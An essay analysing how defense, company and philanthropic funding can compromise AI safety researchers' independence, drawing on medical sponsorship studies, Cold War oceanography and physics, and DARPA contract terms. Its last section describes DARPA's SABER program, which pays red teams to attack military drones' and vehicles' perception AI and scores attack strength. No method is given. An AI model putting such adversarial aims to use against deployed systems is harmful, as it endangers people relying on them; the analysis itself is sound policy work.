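# Military, corporate and philanthropic funding as threats to the independence of AI safety researchers

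## Who pays for AI safety research and how funders influence it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers worry mostly about extreme misuse, such as someone using a model to help design a biological weapon, and about loss of control, where a system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can stop it. Much of the work is technical. Researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They also build safeguards that detect or block dangerous behavior, and try to understand how models work internally (interpretability). In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list many kinds of this work that their organization, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, considers valuable. Some of these researchers work at universities, nonprofits or government institutes,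 and others work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models.

The organizations that pay for AI safety research often have a stake in its findings. Honest research may show that a funder's own system is unsafe or should not be deployed. That system may be a product the company plans to release next month, or something a defense agency's commanders want in the field. A charitable donor has no system to defend, but may have spent ten years and a fortune on a theory of the danger that turns out to be wrong. Even funders close to the industry accept that this is a problem. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba calls for "independent institutions to evaluate model safety". Zaremba cofounded OpenAI and runs the resilience program at the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in the company.

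Independence here means a researcher's practical freedom to choose questions, reach unwelcome conclusions and publish them without loss. A contract that promises complete freedom to publish offers less protection if the researcher expects to lose next year's grant by using it. Independence is a matter of degree, and it is separate from being right, since researchers on a company's payroll can still be correct about its model.

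### Where the money comes from

Nobody seems to keep a full account of AI safety funding. Three sources give the best partial accounts. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, reports its own commitments in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists donors and includes many best guesses. *A genealogy of AI safety* covers grants and government programs up to June 2026, collected by hand.

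| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, own safety teams | no public total | no public total | none |
| AI companies, grants to outsiders | no public total | no public total | scattered announcements |
| Philanthropy | about $500 million | about $1.8 billion expected | Coefficient Giving and the *AI safety funder bulletin*, added together |
| Civil government | no yearly total | about $310 million over several years, to June | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
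| Defense agencies | no public total | no public total | none |

The figures for philanthropy are the most reliable. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 total in the table combines the $351 million with the amounts the bulletin lists for other funders, mainly $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million from Macroscopic. About 70% of the total came from Coefficient Giving, so this is a case of concentrated philanthropy, meaning charitable funding of a field in which one or a few donors supply most of the money.

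These figures are uncertain. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, but its compiler added up public grants from two of the organization's funds, so the count covers a different set of grants. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about twenty times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with $500 million for 2025 unless the two counts define the field differently. The 2026 total is even less certain. Longview's $350 million share comes from doubling half a year's growth, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million share is an estimate by the bulletin's compiler. Zaremba reported more than $130 million in grants nearing completion, but the same program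 also funds work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people, and Zaremba doesn't say how much goes to each.

The largest item of company spending on AI safety is missing from the public record. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, and other public information is not much more exact. To estimate this spending, an outsider would have to guess at headcount, pay and computing costs, and then decide whose work counts as safety, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing both safety and product work.

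Company funding for outsiders is easier to see, and the announced sums look small. In 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a grant program run by the UK's AI Security Institute with a total pool of more than £27 million, according to *OpenAI Strengthening Global AI Safety Infrastructure* (2026). The AI Safety Fund, supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, has had just over $10 million since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Companies also run fellowships and residencies, which Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes as a wider trend among the major developers.

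The government row consists of $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, and about $20 million each from the US National Science Foundation and Australia. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the largest donor's own accounts contradict this. Coefficient Giving committed more in 2025 alone than the total of about $335 million in grants, from all sources, that the paper itemizes for 2024 to mid-2026. The paper leaves out donors' yearly totals to avoid counting the same dollars twice, so its comparison misses a lot of philanthropy.

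Data on AI safety funding is poorest for defense agencies. Agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, fund work on making AI systems reliable and hard to deceive, but whether that counts as AI safety depends on the definition used. There appears to be no public total under any definition, so the military share of the field's funding could be tiny or considerable.

The categories also overlap. OpenAI's $7.5 million reaches researchers through a government body, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely company stock. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that this foundation, together with Anthropic's founders and employees, holds roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to The Next Web. A payout of 10 percent a year would provide about $37 billion for all causes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the established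 donors are also financially exposed to AI companies, naming Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, a main source of Coefficient Giving's money. If Chen is right, a good part of the money in the philanthropy row is tied to the companies' financial interests.

### The levers

A lever is any means by which a funder can change what a researcher studies, finds or says. Evidence that a funder has a lever is much easier to find than evidence that it has used one.

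Funders can influence research through the terms of the work, such as deliverables. A deliverable is a result or product that a researcher must hand over under a contract, often by a set date. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a mild example. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* reports that the fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, and that fellows owe some output. Even if nobody dictates a conclusion, a deadline under five months away favors questions that a person can finish in that time.

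Access is permission to use models, data, computing power or staff that only the funder or the studied company controls. Control over access can give a company influence over researchers even when it doesn't pay them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for the pilot in November 2026. They will serve as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Whatever the final terms, evaluators can't find faults in systems that the company doesn't let them examine.

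Agenda-setting means influencing which questions a field studies by choosing what to fund. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its own service, Tinker, to people doing safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company listed some research directions it found promising and said the list was deliberately incomplete. This influence is light, but credits that work on only one service still steer research toward what that service can do. Berger and Oehlsen point readers to a $40 million call for proposals, which influences research in the same way on a larger scale. Agenda-setting is hard to object to in itself, since funders have to choose what to fund.

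The reputation lever is the credit or blame that funders and researchers get from being linked to each other. Coefficient Giving observes that, in policy work, groups on the political right do better with funders recognized as right of center, and groups working on European policy do better with European funders. Audiences would receive the same research differently depending on who funded it. Funders can benefit too, since a company that pays for outside scrutiny looks more trustworthy, perhaps even before the scrutiny begins.

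Publication review is a funder's right to read, delay, cut or block a text before it appears. Devji and Busse (2017) write in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* that publication agreements constraining academic authors are common in medicine. The outside evaluators embedded at OpenAI publish independently, but the company can ask for a delay and has the right to redact confidential material from their reports. How much it can remove depends largely on how the agreement defines "confidential".

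Funders can influence researchers without any contract clause, because they can stop funding them. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous essay that gets some other sums wrong, Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The filing gives no reason for the drop. A large multi-year grant booked in one year would produce the same pattern, and Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so this doesn't look like punishment. But a laboratory whose income can vary this much has reason to wonder what its main donor will think of a paper, even if the donor doesn't want it to. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single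 source. When the safety laboratory FAR.AI announced over $30 million from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it linked its diverse funding base to "maintaining independence and research integrity".

### What goes wrong, and how visible it is

People usually worry that funding will bias results, making a study more favorable to the funder than the facts warrant. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juices. The odds of a favorable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the whole study than when there was no industry funding. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavorable effect, while seven of the other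 19 did.

A biased result is bad, but critics can still read the paper, check the analysis and repeat the experiment.

Research questions that go unasked are noticeable only when someone compares a whole body of funded work with an independent idea of what it should include. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes how Fabbri and colleagues did this for research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of those projects, 40 percent dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10 percent with highly processed food. The exercise studies may all have been sound individually. In AI safety, the counterpart might be a portfolio full of projects on making a model safer, with none on whether to build it. To identify such a gap, critics would first have to agree on what a balanced portfolio looks like, and they mostly don't because the field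 is young.

The people who know about an unpublished finding often have reasons to keep quiet. Medicine has partial remedies. Trial registries record that a study began, so outsiders can notice if it never reports results. Internal company documents also sometimes become public. As part of the evidence that published trial reports depart from their protocols, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites work by Vedula and colleagues that used such documents on the drug gabapentin. AI safety has no comparable registry, so if a company's team runs an alarming test and shelves it, outsiders have no public record that the test took place.

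### How researchers measure funding effects

The study of funding effects is much more advanced in medicine than in AI. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, describes the usual method, which is to gather trials of a class of drugs, sort them by funder, and compare the outcomes. This is possible because most trial reports list their funding sources and trials in one area are often similar enough to pool.

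The main summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, one of a series of systematic reviews of medical evidence. The reviewers collected 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to Sismondo, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Two assessors extracted the data, and the team pooled the results as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of industry studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so 1 means no difference.

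Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favorable results on whether the treatment works, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored the product, about 63 or 64 of every 100 industry studies would. The ratio for favorable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results on whether treatments work and low for the overall conclusions. On harms they had only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether industry studies were more or less likely to report favorable results.

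Industry studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality. They did better on blinding (1.25, from 1.05 to 1.50), which means hiding from participants or staff who gets which treatment. So the usual checklists don't detect whatever produces the favorable results. The write-up may contribute, since results and conclusions agreed less often in industry studies (0.83, from 0.70 to 0.98), although only six papers supplied data on this.

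Lundh and colleagues write that company sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results, but their design can't fully support that causal claim because sponsors weren't assigned to trials at random. A company may pay for a trial because earlier data suggest that the drug works, in which case an honest trial will tend to favor it. Or it may choose an easy comparison. An overview from 2006, which *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites, found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company or with a different dose of the same drug. Each such trial can be accurate while the literature as a whole misleads. Medical Xpress (2017) reports the routes that Lundh and colleagues say a sponsor could use to influence a trial: framing the question, design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the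 conclusions. The pooled ratio can't show how much each route contributes. The choice of promising drugs is a weaker explanation for the mismatch between results and conclusions, because the results are already known when the conclusions are written.

The effect also varies between fields. In surgery, five of eleven studies found an association between industry sponsorship and positive outcomes, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. So it would be a mistake to assume that the 1.27 figure holds for AI safety.

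Repeating the exercise for AI would be difficult. For *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Among papers whose authors listed only academic affiliations, 15 to 20 percent mentioned a company in the acknowledgements. Three of all the papers searched contained an explicit conflict of interest statement. An analyst can't sort papers by funder when their authors don't name the funder, and safety papers rarely share anything like a standard trial design that would allow an analyst to pool their results.

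### Selection and pressure

Even if better data existed and showed that company-funded researchers more often concluded that AI systems were safe, funders might not have pressured them. The companies could have picked researchers who already agreed with them, which is called a selection effect.

Suppose 100 researchers each assess one AI system. Fifty are optimists, who judge a system safe 80 percent of the time, and fifty are skeptics, who do so 40 percent of the time. A company funds 40 of the optimists and 10 of the skeptics, and a foundation funds the rest. The company's group produces 0.8 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 36 favorable reports out of 50, and the foundation's group produces 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 24 out of 50. Every researcher reported what he or she believed, yet the risk ratio is 1.5, larger than any that Lundh and colleagues found for results or conclusions.

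Now suppose that all 100 researchers are alike and would each judge a system safe 48 percent of the time. The foundation's 50 researchers produce 24 favorable reports. The company's 50 would also have produced 24, but the company persuades 12 researchers to change an unfavorable report to a favorable one. The totals are again 36 for the company and 24 for the foundation, so a table of published results looks the same in both cases.

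These two kinds of influence need different remedies. A contract that guarantees freedom to publish would help the 12 researchers who gave way, but it would not address the selection effect, because the researchers there are already free to publish. That would take a second or third funder with different tastes. Berger and Oehlsen say that they try to support people who disagree with them and with each other. Their example is a pair of papers on whether language models help people make biological weapons, which reached opposing conclusions even though they had funded the groups behind both. This is decent evidence against a crude selection effect, though the funder chose the example.

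Selection and pressure overlap in practice. A researcher who has seen skeptics go without grants may soften a paper before anyone asks, and may not notice doing it. Hagendorff and Meding review research on physicians who say financial incentives don't bias them but whose behavior is biased anyway. Separating selection from pressure would require knowing what the same researcher would have written for a different funder. The closest substitutes are drafts from before and after the funder read them, correspondence about a publication delay, or a researcher whose conclusions changed when their funding did.

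## Military funding of American physics and oceanography in the Cold War

For about forty years, historians have studied the letters, budgets and institutional records of American physicists and ocean scientists whom the military paid after the Second World War. They still disagree about what effect the money had.

### How the military came to pay for university science

Few American scientists had rich patrons before the war. DuBridge (1955), then president of Caltech, wrote in *The American Scientist* that university researchers before 1940 lived in "respectably independent poverty". He thought they had since lost most of the poverty, but that "the independence is still in the balance". Ocean science had been especially poor. In 1940 the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had a scientific staff of eleven and sent out its first expedition on a grant of $10,000.

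World War II convinced the government that national security depended on research. According to Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics*, it was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development by the late 1940s, mainly through the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons complex. University scientists liked the Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, best. Before the civilian National Science Foundation was created in 1950, the office paid for a lot of research that was not tied to a product. Half of its research money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science*.

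The best figures on physics come from the historian Paul Forman, as presented by Kaiser (2020) in a lecture at MIT. Defense agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for basic physics research at American universities in 1949. By 1954 the share was 98 percent, even though the National Science Foundation had opened in between. The total had meanwhile grown by a factor of 25 in about 15 years. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency. That seems fair, but the commission was nominally civilian and paid for most of the big particle accelerators, so the 98 percent includes a good deal of physics with no obvious military use.

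In 1954, physicists who objected to military money could compete for only 2 percent of the funding. AI safety funding is less concentrated, even though Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's philanthropic money. Physics departments also expanded to match the available funding. Kaiser found that the number of physics PhDs rose about twice as fast as in other fields, and later fell more sharply than in any other field.

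Oceanography has no comparable percentage, but it did depend on the Navy. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, overstates this dependence by describing the Office of Naval Research as the field's sole patron for several decades. Other Navy bureaus also funded it, and the National Science Foundation joined them during the 1950s. In 1959 Paul Fye, the director of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, wrote to the foundation that the Office of Naval Research had paid most of the cost of running ships for basic research since the war. He called the support generous and, in physical oceanography, free of restrictions on specific research. He added that expeditions had always depended partly on military projects, and that this had influenced the direction of the science. Fye was asking the foundation for money, so he had a reason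 to stress the problem.

### Whether the money distorted physics

Forman published these counts in his 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics". He argued that military funding had changed the character of physics as well as its size. On his account, American physicists drifted away from trying to understand the basic laws of nature and toward mastering techniques and building devices. He also thought they had lost control of their discipline while believing they still had it.

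Quantum electronics, the field in Forman's title, uses the way atoms and molecules absorb and emit radiation to generate or amplify waves, and it produced the maser and the laser. Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, was central to it. According to Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light*, the armed forces wanted radar that worked at millimeter wavelengths, and physicists wanted the same waves for studying molecules. In 1958, according to Physics Today, the Office of Naval Research asked Townes to organize a conference on the technological uses of these effects, and his committee put "Quantum Electronics" in the conference's name. By 1964 the Air Force found more than 500 research groups working on the laser. So a military office helped give the field its public identity, and military interest helped it grow very fast.

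Townes wanted to do the work that the Navy and the Air Force wanted done, so none of this required an order. This is the selection effect again, but here the funder was so large that its preferences could change the makeup of a whole discipline. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes the historian Stuart Leslie on how the needs of the national security state similarly shaped engineering education at MIT.

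Some cases fit Forman's claim poorly, though. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (Peebles, 2016) describes a Princeton group that took money from military agencies and worked on questions such as whether gravity has been getting weaker as the universe ages. In 1967 Dicke and a colleague reported that the Sun was slightly flattened, by about 5 parts in 100,000, which would have been a serious problem for Einstein's theory. Other physicists disliked the result, and later measurements went against it. It is hard to see what the armed forces stood to gain from any of this. The group shows that a physicist could take military money and still pursue ideas with no evident use, but one group doesn't refute a claim about a whole discipline.

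The evidence about neglected questions is less clear. After the war, American physicists showed little interest in what quantum mechanics implies about reality, and they responded coolly to the physicist David Bohm's alternative interpretation. According to *Science and exile*, the historian Russell Olwell used Forman's argument to help explain this, along with Bohm's left-wing reputation in the McCarthy years and the pragmatic temper of American physics. These factors were all present in the United States at the same time, so it's difficult to say how much military funding contributed.

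Kevles replied to Forman in 1990. He accepted that military patronage was pervasive and that it mattered, but he rejected the word "distorted". He argued that physics is what physicists do, so Cold War physics had no true course to depart from, and that historians should explain what happened rather than what might have happened under other patrons. He also maintained that physicists had kept control of their intellectual agenda. He pointed out that physics flourished in these years, including particle physics as well as fields that mattered directly to defense, such as microelectronics.

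Forman established that American physics depended on military funding, and nobody seems to dispute his numbers, but he could not establish what physicists would have studied on civilian money. Comparing their work before and after the war doesn't settle the question, because physics was changing anyway as physicists found new particles with new machines.

Kevles is right that calling a science distorted requires a standard for what it should have been. But someone can think a civilian patron would have funded different physics without believing that physics has an essence. And whether physicists kept control of their agenda is a factual question that can't be settled by defining physics. An essay in Berfrois noted that historians were still arguing sharply over Forman's description of physics as distorted nearly a quarter-century after the Soviet Union collapsed.

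The dispute over definitions matters less for AI safety than for physics, because AI safety has a stated purpose. If a likely route to disaster goes unstudied because no funder is interested in the topic, the field has failed by its own standard.

### What the Navy's money did for ocean science

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard who trained as a geologist, took up the question again in *Science on a Mission* (2021). She used the archives of the main oceanographic institutions to trace particular discoveries and disputes, rather than counting dollars. She concluded that Navy money produced a great deal of both knowledge and ignorance.

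Her best example of this knowledge is a theory of how the deep ocean circulates. The temperature of the sea drops quickly with depth in a layer called the thermocline. The layer bends sound, which made it a serious problem for Navy crews hunting submarines with sonar, so the Navy paid for research on it. Henry Stommel of Woods Hole wondered why the layer existed, since heat spreading down from the surface should blur it away. In his model with the physicist Arnold Arons, cold water sinks in a few places near the poles, spreads through the depths and rises slowly almost everywhere else, and the rising water keeps the thermocline sharp. Others who studied deep currents had mostly ignored the layer. A practical problem had led Stommel to a basic discovery that might have taken longer if his funder had not needed to find submarines.

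Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023), reviewing *Science on a Mission*, treat this as a separate kind of influence, in which a funder's problems change how scientists picture what they study. It worked well for Stommel but badly for marine biology. Oceanographers funded by the Navy learned to see the sea as a medium for sound and submarines and overlooked it as an "abode of life", a phrase that Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* (2021) quotes from the book.

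In the early 1960s a group of scientists at Woods Hole, including Stommel, decided that Fye cared too much about the Navy's needs and too little about basic science, and asked the trustees to remove him. The trustees refused, and the group left. They objected to the research agenda, and Oreskes doesn't claim that anyone altered their results. A former program manager at the Office of Naval Research, who reviewed the book and had worked down the hall from Stommel, says the military never told him what to do. Both accounts can be true, because a scientist can be free to choose his own projects while his institution increasingly takes on other work.

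### The submarine *Alvin*

The story of *Alvin*, a small research submarine that carries people to the deep seafloor, shows how funders can influence research in several ways at once. In the popular version, scientists suspected that there were hot springs along the mid-ocean ridges, where the Earth's crust is thin, and used *Alvin* to look for them. In 1977, in one of the century's major discoveries in ocean science, they found the springs, surrounded by communities of animals that live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

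Oreskes found a different origin for *Alvin* in the archives. The Navy wanted a vessel to help salvage things lost at sea, including sunken submarines, and to support a network of underwater listening devices for tracking Soviet ones. During the planning, few scientists at Woods Hole could think of much use for it. The Navy had paid for *Alvin*, the only vessel of its kind open to these researchers, and had first access to it. For its first three years *Alvin* worked on Navy missions, including the search for a hydrogen bomb that an American aircraft had lost off the coast of Spain. Scientists could not use it for basic research until those missions were over, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts.

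Once the scientists did get *Alvin*, the Navy shaped their agenda by requiring projects to fit its "mission profile", which favored subjects such as sound transmission and salvage. In 1965 a biologist proposed using *Alvin* to look for giant squid, but the Navy had little interest in sea life and the search didn't go ahead. According to Science News, nobody photographed a live giant squid in the deep until Japanese scientists did in 2004. The Navy may not have delayed this, since *Alvin* might have found nothing, and the former program manager fairly points out that every funder has to turn down most ideas. The example is weak alone, but it is more persuasive given how poorly funded marine biology was in general in these decades, because a funder that was only short of money would be expected to reject proposals in every field.

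Oceanographers used to joke that they painted their projects blue, meaning that they presented pure science as useful to the Navy to get money. Oreskes thinks they more often painted them white, describing military projects afterwards as pure science. She says that most histories of *Alvin* have "expunged" its first three years. *Issues in Science and Technology* suggests that this word may be an exaggeration. The former program manager offers an innocent explanation, that the authors left out the other dives because they were writing about scientific ones. He also says that fuller accounts of the early years exist. That weakens the charge of concealment, but the popular version would still mislead readers about why *Alvin* was built.

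### Secrecy

The Navy classified much of what its scientists learned about the seafloor, since detailed depth charts help submarines navigate and hide. Classification is the strongest form of publication review, because a researcher who publishes anyway may be committing a crime. It also let officials decide who could see the data, since access required a security clearance. They refused one to Harald Sverdrup, the Norwegian director of Scripps, after colleagues accused him of being a Nazi. He later left the United States and stopped working in oceanography.

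Secrecy did the most damage to the theory that became plate tectonics. Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist with good Navy connections, proposed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. Geologists needed to know the shape of the seafloor in detail to judge the idea. Hess lobbied the Navy to declassify the key data but failed. Others got around the rules by publishing "degraded" maps, which Watkins and Ohnesorge describe as coarse enough to show the overall picture while hiding the underlying measurements. Readers could see the ridges but couldn't check the work properly. In 1966 George Woollard, the president of the American Geophysical Union, complained that earth scientists were reading too much into limited data. Researchers had in fact collected more data than ever, but most of the profession didn't know what existed.

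Oreskes argues that classifying the seafloor data delayed modern plate tectonics. Nobody can test how much sooner the theory would have emerged with open charts, and it did win acceptance by the end of the 1960s. Still, this part of her case has held up best. Even the former program manager, who rejects most of the book, agrees that classification inhibited research. He objects that she blames funding for a problem that secrecy caused. The distinction is useful for AI safety because a defense agency could avoid this kind of harm by funding open research. But in this case the funding and the secrecy were linked, because the Navy paid for the surveys and also decided who could read them.

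### What the scientists said about it

In 2000 the Office of Naval Research collected interviews with oceanographers it had supported, and most praised it for backing basic science. Oreskes suggests that they played down the Navy's role because they worried about losing control of their science, and because taking direction from the state sounded uncomfortably Soviet. She mostly doesn't accuse them of bad faith. The philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that many of the oceanographers also shared the Navy's view of the Cold War, so its priorities seemed like common sense. They conclude more generally that scientists' testimony about their own motives becomes unreliable when one patron dominates a field. The physicians who deny that payments affect their prescribing are in a similar position.

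This reasoning goes too far if it treats both admissions and denials of Navy influence as evidence of influence, because then no interview could count against the theory. Oreskes mostly avoids this problem by relying on documents from the time, such as rejected proposals and letters about classification. But people write to funders in ways they think funders will like, so these documents can also be unreliable.

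The former program manager gives a good example of this from his time as a young researcher at Woods Hole in the early 1970s. He and his colleagues sent proposals to the Office of Naval Research, got the money, and later came across an internal document that explained the military relevance of their work. Officials had made up the explanation so that the project would qualify. A historian who found only that document might conclude that the Navy had directed the research. The former manager spent years at the office and has its reputation to defend, but his story is specific and rather plausible. However, officials could invent a use for research on currents much more easily than for research on squid, so this freedom went to people whose subjects were already close to the Navy's interests.

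He also complains that Oreskes never found a case of Navy money corrupting a result. That seems roughly correct. The closest case in the book is that of Charles Hollister, a marine geologist at Woods Hole who campaigned for burying nuclear waste under the seabed. According to Watkins and Ohnesorge, he disputed or disregarded evidence that this might be unsafe. A government decision in favor of the seabed would have kept his research going, but his money for this work came from the Department of Energy, after his earlier funding had run out. Jouvenet (2022), in *L'océan sous surveillance*, admires the book but finds its contrast between autonomy and control too binary, and the *Alvin* and Stommel stories tend to support that criticism.

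### How far the comparison goes

The Navy needed correct answers, because its own crews would have suffered if an oceanographer had told it what it wanted to hear about how sound travels under water. Issues in Science and Technology contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which financed research to spread doubt, and finds no malicious intent in the Navy's case. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, has compared the Cold War military with today's technology companies. Unlike the Navy, however, a company may profit from inaccurate research, such as a flattering safety report. Oreskes's book doesn't compare the Navy with private funders, so it can't show which is worse.

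The Navy was also not paying researchers to evaluate the Navy itself or its equipment, whereas an AI company may pay for an evaluation of its own model, and a defense agency may pay researchers to test a system it plans to use. The Cold War record is therefore a better guide to how defense funding affects general research, such as work on why AI systems are easy to deceive, than to how it affects evaluations of an agency's own equipment.

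An important exception was research on the harm that Navy sonar and other loud equipment could do to whales, which would have been research on the Navy itself. Watkins and Ohnesorge note that the neglect of marine biology discouraged this work. The gap became obvious in the 1990s, when oceanographers proposed to measure ocean warming by timing loud sounds across long distances, since sound travels faster in warmer water. Biologists and the public asked what the noise would do to marine mammals. After decades of Navy funding, the oceanographers had few ties to biologists and no convincing answer. The Office of Naval Research did fund several National Research Council studies of sound and marine mammals, and the former program manager, who handled that money, says that the office did not direct them at all.

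## Contract terms in defense, company and foundation grants

Historians had to reconstruct the Navy's influence on oceanography from letters and rejected proposals. Before applying for funding, researchers today can read some of the terms that would give a funder influence over their work.

### A DARPA contract to attack military AI

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) seeks a red team, a group of experts who play the enemy, to attack the American military's AI and find out how easily someone could disrupt self-driving ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. This work overlaps with AI safety research on robustness, but SABER focuses on AI that interprets sensor data and excludes generative AI, so it mostly doesn't cover the chatbots and agents that worry AI safety researchers.

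DARPA defines the problem in detail. The research teams supply attack techniques or combine them into a toolkit, other contractors supply the vehicles, and a government team carries out the attacks and measures the damage. The program lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments that last a week and that key researchers must attend. The final two months are for packaging the deliverables.

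DARPA also defines success, using a score it calls ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the attacked system's performance as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the w's are weights that depend on the setting. A stronger, faster or cheaper attack scores higher. DARPA expects the score to rise 10 percent above a baseline by the third month of each exercise, 20 percent by the sixth and 40 percent by the ninth.

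Suppose each weight is one third, an attack leaves a drone with 80 percent of its normal performance, and time and cost are both 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.6, so ARTE is about 1.67. To raise ARTE by 40 percent, to about 2.33, without changing time or cost, the attack would have to leave the drone with about 29 percent of its normal performance.

Under SABER, DARPA pays researchers to find faults in military systems and rewards them for finding more. A drug company that sponsors a trial of its own product usually hopes researchers will find few. But SABER's scoring still influences which faults researchers look for. A team that suspects a rare failure has little reason to look for it if triggering it would take months and a lot of money.

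The lead organization on each team in DARPA's SABER program must be American and have at least three US citizens with SECRET clearances in key management posts. DARPA wrote in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that permanent residents might take part in some capacity, but not in classified or otherwise controlled work. That excludes many people in a field as international as AI.

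Contractors can usually keep the patents on what they invent with federal money, while the government gets a license to use the inventions. When DARPA judges proposals, it considers whether a bidder's intellectual property claims would make it harder to pass the technology on to the military, which gives bidders a reason to claim less.

DARPA expects the winning teams to need its permission before they publish any information or results from the program. The standard clause in DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* requires written approval from the agency's Public Release Center. According to DARPA's *Public release*, researchers should ask at least three weeks ahead, and the rule covers speeches and website content as well as articles. Officials carry out a "security and policy review", and the word "policy" is broad enough to allow objections that have little to do with military secrets, whether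 or not officials use it that way.

DARPA has several ways to stop paying. It reserves the right to fund work in increments, with options to continue at the end of a phase, and it can decline an option without finding fault with the work. US procurement contracts have also long allowed the government to end them for its own convenience. SABER teams may instead get an "other transaction", a more flexible agreement with negotiated terms.

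### When defense-funded research is free to publish

SABER is not typical of defense funding for universities. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, protects fundamental research. DARPA's *Fundamental research* quotes the directive's definition, which covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, but not proprietary research or industrial development. Officials who want to keep fundamental research secret for security reasons must classify it, unless a statute allows another form of control.

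The definition is a little circular, because research qualifies partly by being the kind that people normally publish. The terms of an award therefore help determine whether the research qualifies. A university that signs away its freedom to publish can disqualify its own work, and export controls may then limit which foreign colleagues can see it.

DARPA promises that its fundamental research awards will be free from publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements. It makes exceptions when national security requires control, or when the work is very likely to reveal how well particular military systems perform or how to make technologies critical to defense. Researchers can see in each solicitation whether the work counts as fundamental before they apply. A study of why image-recognition models are easy to fool would probably qualify, but a measurement of how far a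 printed pattern slows down a specific Army vehicle would not. A university subcontractor on a restricted program can also avoid these restrictions if the lead contractor and the researchers determine that its unclassified share is fundamental and the contracting office certifies this.

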